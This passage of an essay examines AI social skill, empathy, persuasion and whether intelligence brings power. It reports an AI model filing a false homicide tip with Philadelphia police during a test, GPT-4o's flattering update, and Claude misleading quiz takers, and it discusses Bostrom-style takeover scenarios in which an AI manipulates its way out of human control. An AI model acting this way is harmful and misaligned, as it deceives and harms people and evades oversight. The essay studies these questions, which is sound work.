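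Many of these failures came from poor memory and record-keeping, which are probably easier to fix than bad judgement. A monthly calendar reminder could have brought up the attendance policy. But Luna is one agent in one shop, so its results can't show how often AI managers would fail, or how a person with no retail experience would have done with the same $100,000.

### A false tip about a murder

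On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing, when it had none.

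Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police responded that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". The tip probably did little harm because it had gone to spam, which the model could not have predicted.

For producing examples, this form was like any other on the web, but a false tip could have wasted a week of a detective's time and given the victim's mother false hope. The model very probably knew enough to avoid this. If someone had asked it whether people should send the police invented tips about murders, it would almost certainly have said no. In the experiment on everyday norms, where language models outdid nearly all the human participants, the researchers asked how appropriate each act was. Nobody asked the model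 in Philadelphia, so it had to notice for itself that there was a question to consider.

Damasio's patients had a similar problem, but a machine's instructions may be partly responsible for it. Haiku's instructions were to act on whatever page came up. People also send the police false tips, but hoaxers usually understand what they are doing, and few employees asked to try out some websites would report a murder as practice. Still, a single incident can't show how often a model would do this, or how a stronger one would behave.

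### When approval replaces a person's interests

Claudius lost the shop money by giving customers what they asked for, but a model can also harm people by pleasing them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

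OpenAI later said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that limited flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt that the new version was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, so the company released it.

An invented example shows how a small change of this kind can matter. Suppose training favours whichever reply has the higher total of

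quality score + *w* × approval score

where *w* is the weight on users' approval. An honest reply to a bad business plan gets 7 for quality and 6 for approval, and a flattering one gets 6 and 8. The totals are 7 + 6*w* and 6 + 8*w*, so the honest reply wins as long as *w* is below 0.5. Above that, training rewards flattery, even though nobody chose flattery as a goal and quality still counts for something.

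People rate a reply seconds after reading it, before they can know whether the advice was good. A manager who wins over a colleague with a vague promise of promotion would also get an excellent rating that afternoon. Ratings made after the outcome is known would be more useful, but they are much harder to collect.

People flatter too, and many bosses surround themselves with flatterers. But a human flatterer reaches only the people he knows, while one update changed how ChatGPT spoke to everyone who used that model. OpenAI could also undo the change in a few days, much faster than anyone could break human flatterers of the habit.

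AI companions that respond to feelings can improve a user's own wellbeing but may harm their relationships with other people, according to research by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria, described in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026). The researchers began with public comments about Replika, a popular companion app, on Reddit, YouTube and Trustpilot. They concluded that both effects are stronger when the companion appears in augmented reality than in plain text.

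People who post about Replika are probably more attached to it, or angrier with it, than most users, so the comments alone are weak evidence. The possibility is still worth taking seriously, because a companion that always has time and never takes offence could make ordinary friends seem like hard work. Measuring only how users feel after a chat would miss this, just as the thumbs-up ratings missed the flattery.

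### Better replies, but people still choose a person

If these faults disappeared and people judged an AI's responses to their troubles to be better than other people's, would they prefer the AI? Psychologists at Penn State, including Joshua Wenger and Daryl Cameron, tested something close to this. They let participants choose whether to receive empathy from a person or an AI, and had them rate how empathetic the replies were and how much effort seemed to have gone into them.

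Participants rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said the replies made them feel more heard, cared for and validated, yet they tended to choose the human ones. Wenger calls this the "AI empathy choice paradox" in the Social Science Research Institute's *Q&A*. Even in a study where trained crisis responders wrote the human replies, the AI's replies still got higher ratings most of the time.

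Lack of experience with AI doesn't seem to explain the preference, because people who used AI often were no more likely to choose its empathy. However, some participants did want empathy from AI.

The psychologist Anat Perry suggests that empathy matters to us partly because the other person gives something up to offer it. A friend who stays on the phone for an hour when she is tired shows that we are worth an hour to her. An AI makes no such sacrifice. The ratings complicate this theory, since participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than people had, perhaps because they judged the text as if a person had written it. But perceived effort raised empathy ratings more for human replies than for the AI's, and when effort seemed high, the ratings for human replies were much closer to the AI's.

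All the human replies in the study came from strangers. Cameron suggests that people might accept a clumsier response from a close friend because of their relationship. If so, participants would prefer people even more strongly in an experiment that used friends instead of strangers, though they might also rate the friends' replies higher.

### Skill and standing

The paradox is less puzzling if people want both skill and standing. Skill is how good someone's judgement or reply is. Standing is what gives the same words or decision more force from one source than from another. For example, only the umpire can give a batsman out, even if the crowd sees the ball just as well.

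Luna's decision to dismiss the late employee helps separate an AI's skill as a manager from whether people accept it as one. The decision was defensible, and Luna had been more lenient than a human manager would have been. Even so, Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found it "nauseating and disgusting" to have an AI as a manager. It's very unlikely that they objected because Luna was too strict. One employee who didn't mind told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had", but he also called his boss "a damn near non-entity", which suggests that he didn't see Luna as much of an authority.

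People have standing partly because they can be held accountable. Fortune (2026) quotes Matthew Kropp of the consultancy BCG as saying that AI "doesn't have responsibility" and can't be hired or fired. If a manager dismisses someone unfairly, the employee can confront him, complain to his superiors or take him to a tribunal, and the manager may lose his own job. Nothing comparable can happen to Luna. Kropp also thinks that employees become lazier when they work with AI tools presented as people, because they feel they can pass responsibility to the tool.

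A company can take responsibility for its AI, however, as it does for its lifts. Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works in Luna's shop and guarantees their pay, so employees can take grievances to the company. The Next Web points out that the question will be harder when no one is responsible for the agent. Even when a company is responsible, the people in charge may learn of a problem late, as they did in Philadelphia.

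Shared stakes are another source of standing. Suppose the manager promises his colleague that her name will be on the final report. Breaking the promise would save him ten hours of argument with his own boss but lose him an hour a week of her cooperation, so he gains only if they will work together for less than ten more weeks. If she knows they will share an office for years, she has good reason to believe him, even if she doesn't think he is especially honest. An AI that loses nothing when she stops cooperating can't reassure her this way. It would have to rely on a record of kept promises, or on a company that would lose customers if the AI broke its promises.

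Having no stake can also be an advantage. People take disputes to mediators and judges because they have nothing to gain from the result, and the language model that proposed better deals to pairs of negotiators was in a similar position. Some users of AI companions like that they can speak without fear of judgement. Someone ashamed of a debt may find it easier to tell a machine than to tell his brother, who might worry about getting his own money back.

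So being human is an advantage in some roles but not in others, and that advantage depends less on skill than the word "better" suggests. A model could probably write a more graceful apology than the manager could, but it can't apologise for giving the project away, because he did that. Cameron suggests that a person too tired to write one more condolence message might use AI as a guide, and the manager could do the same. If his colleague found out that he had pasted in a whole apology written by AI, she might reasonably wonder whether he was sorry. Luna's output included the sensible recommendation to dismiss the employee in a conversation, and a person from the lab had that conversation with him.

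## Would greater general intelligence bring greater social skill and power?

Luna had authority over its staff because Andon Labs had put it in charge of a shop, not because it had won anyone over. A more intelligent system might well be better with people than Luna, but it would not necessarily gain more power over them, since charming and clever people often work for people who are neither.

### Charisma comes from the brain too

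In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. They include hacking, technology research and social manipulation, which the AI could use to win supporters, steer governments or talk its way out of human control. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A system that could beat any single negotiator might still fall well short of that threshold.

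Bostrom suggests that an AI with strong AI research skills could use them to build the social skills it lacked.

In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the brain produces charm, often unconsciously, just as it produces engineering skill. They are answering the common objection that intelligence isn't everything, because charismatic politicians and pop stars do better in life than most physicists. By "intelligence" they mean whatever separates humans from mice, not what separates nerds from everyone else.

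This is a good answer to anyone who thinks social skill is entirely separate from intelligence. If brains can produce charisma, a machine could probably have it too. But a machine won't necessarily become more charismatic as it gets better at mathematics and programming, because a person can be excellent at engineering and very bad at socializing. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by counting charisma as part of intelligence. Greater intelligence then brings greater social skill more or less by definition, and the open question is whether the systems companies actually build will improve at everything or only at some things.

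Broad definitions of intelligence also have odd results. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

### What a machine gains without understanding people any better

A future AI that understood people exactly as well as the manager does could still have several advantages over him. If it thought a thousand times faster than he does, a one-second pause after "It's fine" would give it the equivalent of 17 minutes to consider its reply. It could remember every promise it had made to his colleague in six years. Copies of it could also talk to all four thousand employees on the same afternoon and be as patient in the last conversation as in the first.

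Speed, memory and copying let a system apply ordinary insight into people more often and more consistently, which can help a lot even without new insight. Goldberg's formulas outperformed the clinicians they were based on just by being consistent. Today's systems have these advantages only in part. Luna, for example, lost track of its own staff handbook.

Experience pooled over millions of conversations is different, because it could lead to new insight. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, estimate that a worker reads or hears about 5,000 tokens a day, or roughly 2 million a year. At that rate, it would take 500,000 years to get through a trillion tokens of training text. (They say 5 million years, but that doesn't match their own figures.) A manager who has 20 conversations a day will have about 200,000 in a forty-year career. A service that handles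 ten million a day has as many in one day as fifty such managers have in their whole careers.

With this many cases, a company can detect differences that no individual would ever notice. Suppose it wants to know which of two wordings of an apology works better. By a common rule of thumb, the number of conversations it needs with each wording is about

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the average success rate and *d* is the difference between the two rates. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the wordings succeed about half the time and differ by 20 percentage points, the company needs 16 × 0.25/0.04 = 100 conversations with each. If they differ by 2 points, it needs 10,000. A manager who apologises five times a year couldn't find the better wording by trial and error even if the difference were large, while the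 service could do it in a few minutes. A hundred small improvements of this kind might add up to a big one.

However, the service has to record whether each apology worked, and that may not be clear for months. People also change their behaviour in response. An apology that has worked ten thousand times may stop working once employees find out that they all got the same one.

### The dog and the bone

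The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI may come to far exceed people in many fields, but doubt that social manipulation will be one of them. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows that extra intelligence soon stops helping.

An invented example shows how this could happen with adults. A firm asks 100 employees to work over a holiday weekend. Thirty would agree no matter who asked, and forty have commitments that no conversation could change. Whether the other thirty agree depends on the persuader.

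| Persuader | Share of the undecided thirty won over | Total who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 45 |
| Excellent | 90% | 57 |
| Perfect | 100% | 60 |

An excellent persuader convinces twelve more people than an average one, but a perfect persuader would convince only three more than an excellent one. If the best human persuaders are already close to perfect, a machine can't do much better, however intelligent it is.

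The dog is a weaker example than it looks, though. A cleverer argument doesn't help with a dog because a dog can't follow one, but the manager's colleague can. People have also used their intelligence to change how dogs behave, through breeding and training rather than talk. Generations of breeding and months of training have produced retrievers that hand over a dead duck uneaten.

Nobody knows the limit on how far people can be persuaded. In short text conversations with strangers, AI systems shifted opinions further than champion debaters did, so the debaters had evidently not reached the limit in that setting. The limit may be much lower when someone has a strong interest in saying no.

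A persuader who can choose whom to approach can also get around the ceiling by trying many people. If each person has a 1% chance of agreeing to something foolish, the chance that at least one of 300 will agree is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. Swindlers already rely on this, and an AI with many copies could approach far more people than they can. This doesn't help the manager, who needs one particular woman to stay for the handover.

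Barak and Edelman also think that extra intelligence is of limited use in long-term planning, because beyond some point the world is too unpredictable for an elaborate plan to beat a simple one. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. They expect AI engineers to be far better than human ones, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a person with good AI advice.

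In reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, points to chess, where teams of a person and a computer beat the strongest computers playing alone until around 2013, when the human partner stopped contributing anything. Human chief executives could likewise stop contributing, unless they have something the machine lacks, such as facts that nobody has told it.

### Power from position and allies

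The manager could give the project away because his firm had made him a manager. His colleague may be more intelligent, but that wouldn't have enabled her to stop him.

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that power usually comes mainly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. On this account, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate, not because he would win a contest of pure reasoning. Richard Trevithick, by contrast, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty.

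However, Trevithick's country benefited greatly from people like him. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ is only modestly related to a person's income, but that average IQ is strongly related to how well a nation does. The second finding is much less secure than the first, because many national IQ figures come from small or unrepresentative samples. Patel's wider point doesn't depend on that finding. He expects fully automated companies to outcompete ordinary ones in the usual commercial ways, which is different from a single AI outwitting everybody.

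Other people also get in the way of clever plans. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis, Elkus (2023) borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for the world's resistance to plans. His main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it with a very small circle and relied on informants, spies and officers who reported what he wanted to hear. An AI that relied on people for information could be misled in the same way. People also learn to exploit machines that manage them. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares.

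Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, questions whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, but no animal gained control of the planet. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Mice get along perfectly well with much smaller brains than elephants have.

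These arguments are more convincing against the idea of an isolated genius than against a system that can gain a position of power. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that the most powerful people aren't the cleverest, but points out that they hire the cleverest, and that an AI with money could hire people too. A reader's comment on Patel's essay adds that thousands of copies of one model could cooperate closely from the start, while a politician needs years to build a coalition. But the copies might work together badly, as Claudius and its AI boss did.

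The simplest way for an AI to gain power is for someone to give it some, as Andon Labs did with Luna. If companies and governments delegate more decisions to AI because it makes them well, or just cheaply, its power will grow whether or not it becomes charming. The claim that power comes from position is probably right, but people can give positions to machines.

### Learning from people is slow

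Keeping a colleague's trust is harder for a model to practise than mathematics, because the results take time to appear and the model can't repeat a meeting to see how a different reply would have turned out. In mathematics, its answers can be checked in a moment and it can try again a million times.

Barak and Edelman turn this into an argument about reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a system tries actions and receives rewards. Suppose the reward comes only at the end of a series of *H* steps, and each step has a probability *q* of leading to a dead end. The chance of getting through to a useful result is

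(1 − *q*)^*H*

If *q* is 5%, the chance falls quickly as the series gets longer:

| Steps before the result | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

A chess program can make up for this by playing enormous numbers of games and returning to any position, but each attempt with people takes time and may damage somebody's goodwill.

Developers could pay people to practise with the model, but this is expensive, and paid strangers don't react as long-time colleagues would. Having models practise with each other would cost less, but a model might learn tricks that work only on other models. SocialArena also found that models are still poor judges of which reply people would prefer.

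Running many copies doesn't fully solve the problem either. A company could run a million working relationships at once and learn a great deal from how they stood after six months. But each round of learning would still take six months, so the company would get only two rounds a year.

This may be the best argument against a large social advantage for machines, because it explains why progress in mathematics needn't carry over to dealing with people. However, the formula assumes that no feedback arrives before the end, and in practice there are earlier signs, such as whether the colleague still answers messages. Rewarding such signs makes learning much easier, but it can also teach the wrong lesson, as OpenAI found when it gave weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. Companies may also already have plenty of feedback on short conversations in their chat records, since some users say outright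 that an answer has changed their mind.

Models have also become good at some social tasks with very little practice of this kind. They learned mostly from text to estimate how appropriate people think it is to laugh at a job interview. General ability may keep carrying over to social tasks, but nobody knows how far.

Slow feedback limits how good a machine can become at long relationships, but it has limited people too. After an employee resigns, a manager can't go back and try a different approach either. A machine therefore wouldn't need to learn very efficiently to overtake people.

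### Clever leaders and clever groups

Greater intelligence may bring social power only up to a point, judging by a 2017 study of leadership. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton studied 379 business leaders from 30 countries. Each took an IQ test, and about eight colleagues rated how they led. Ratings rose with IQ up to a score of about 120 and fell above it.

The researchers expected a peak at roughly this point. In 1985 Simonton had proposed that a leader needs to be cleverer than the group, but not so much cleverer that the group can't follow the leader. His model put the best level at about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, above the group's average. The peak therefore depends on the group, and a group of physicists might want a cleverer leader than a sales team would.

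The study measured how colleagues perceived the leaders, not whether their companies prospered. Few people have very high IQs, so the fall after the peak is harder to estimate than the rise before it.

Barak and Edelman instead use Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests as evidence. The average score is 5, and the standard deviation is 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
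|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about 3 standard deviations above average, which they clearly don't.

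That standard is too demanding. Suppose the top jobs go to the one man in a thousand who has the most of whatever gets people to the top, including ambition, health and useful friends. On a bell curve, those men average about 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on that mixture. Their average test score should then be 3.37 × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the score and the mixture. The average of 0.85 for bosses of large companies gives *r* ≈ 0.25. An average of 3 would require *r* ≈ 0.89, leaving almost no room for other factors. So the Swedish data suggest that this kind of intelligence helps people become leaders but is only a modest part of what they need. Bosses of larger companies also scored higher than those of smaller ones.

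A later study of Swedish chief executives fits this. In 2018 Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer reported that the typical head of a large company was in the top 5% of men on a combination of cognitive ability, personality traits and height, but ranked lower on cognitive ability alone.

A group's success may depend even less on how intelligent its members are. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks like solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. Their performance correlated only weakly with their members' average intelligence (0.15), and more strongly with how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking did worse. If this holds for mixed groups of people and machines,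 an AI that answered every remark at length could make a team less effective even if everything it wrote was correct.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed the finding in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Taking turns and the number of women in the group, which Woolley's team had also linked to success, made no detectable difference. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found that some groups were better across tasks, and that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. The larger data set favours Woolley's view, but she and several of her original colleagues produced much of it, and exactly how much individual intelligence matters is still unsettled.

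This evidence may not apply to machines. Antonakis's curve describes people whose scores lie within a fairly narrow range, and there is no good reason to think the trend continues far outside it. If very clever leaders do badly because others can't understand them, a machine could explain things more simply, provided it noticed that people were confused. People who spend years studying physics also have less time to practise social skills, whereas a company can train a model on both.

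People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which is why a single IQ score is useful. This may be less true of machines. On the NICE test, the two models with the highest overall scores had the lowest scores for communication. We can reasonably expect a brilliant person to have at least ordinary common sense about other people, but we can't assume the same of a model.

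### A prediction from 2025

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made one of the few testable predictions in this debate. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they wrote that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They said this applied particularly to teams of trained humans, and especially to those with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

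Their reason was that much of the error in these tasks comes from chance and can't be reduced, and that people are already close to the limit. They argued that machines beat people at chess because speed matters there, but that in most areas it doesn't.

The forecasting half of the claim has held up so far, though only just. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems had matched superforecasters and a team of bots had matched a team of professionals, but neither had clearly outperformed the humans. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. Good Judgment objects that the benchmark questions aren't like the new geopolitical situations its clients ask about, which are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

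*AI is Not Normal Technology* said in 2026 that both halves of the prediction were already being falsified. On forecasting, it cited evidence that language models had overtaken the median member of the public, which doesn't contradict a claim about trained people. It also cited a projection that models would match superforecasters by mid-2027. Models matched them about a year earlier than projected, which makes the original prediction look less safe than the tie alone would.

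Much now depends on whether AI forecasters stop near the human level or go past it. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander considers an older study in which prediction markets had errors only 3% to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. That could mean the simple models were already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. He still sees about a 70% chance that there is room to improve. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that he relies too much on extrapolating recent progress. It also argues that a low ceiling on forecasting would support the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's view less than he allows.

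The persuasion half is harder to judge. AI has beaten professionals at changing opinions and at raising money for charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected this kind of evidence. They discussed an earlier test in which an AI tried to get people to give up a £20 bonus, and pointed out that people often donate to charity voluntarily. The fundraising result involved an even smaller sacrifice, since people were giving away only part of a £1 bonus.

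The quiz in which Claude argued for wrong answers comes closer to testing the prediction, because people lost money if they believed it, and it misled them more often than human persuaders did. But those persuaders were untrained, and the quiz takers thought they were choosing the right answer. Deceiving someone about a fact is different from getting them to do what they know is bad for them, and it's unclear which of these the prediction covers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points to suicides after long conversations with chatbots. These cases are a serious reason for concern, but there is no comparison with what a manipulative person could have done.

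Researchers can't ethically try to talk people into seriously harming themselves, so nobody may ever test AI persuasion properly. Even people who are very worried about AI persuasion don't think it is superhuman yet. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) concludes that AIs probably don't out-persuade professionals outside the lab. Linch uses "persuasion" broadly, to include building relationships and influencing whole populations. In December, Linch wrote in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) that AI's social influence was well within the human range, but reasonably likely to exceed that of the best people in the near future.

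Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning about persuasion has held up less well than their prediction. They thought people were near the limit of persuasiveness and that speed was mostly irrelevant. But the AI clearly beat champion debaters, and it lost its lead over the coached ones only when it had to match their speed and length.

The two apparently haven't published a reply to these results. The closest thing to one is a caveat in their original essay that it wasn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion. If slow typing also counts as a minor weakness, the coached debaters drew with the AI and the prediction still stands. Otherwise, AI has already beaten trained people at the closest thing to the task that anyone has tested.

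In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to defend their wider view against the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. Their reply covers misuse and regulation but doesn't return to forecasting or persuasion. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they are expanding the framework into a book, where they could specify how large a lead would count as meaningful.
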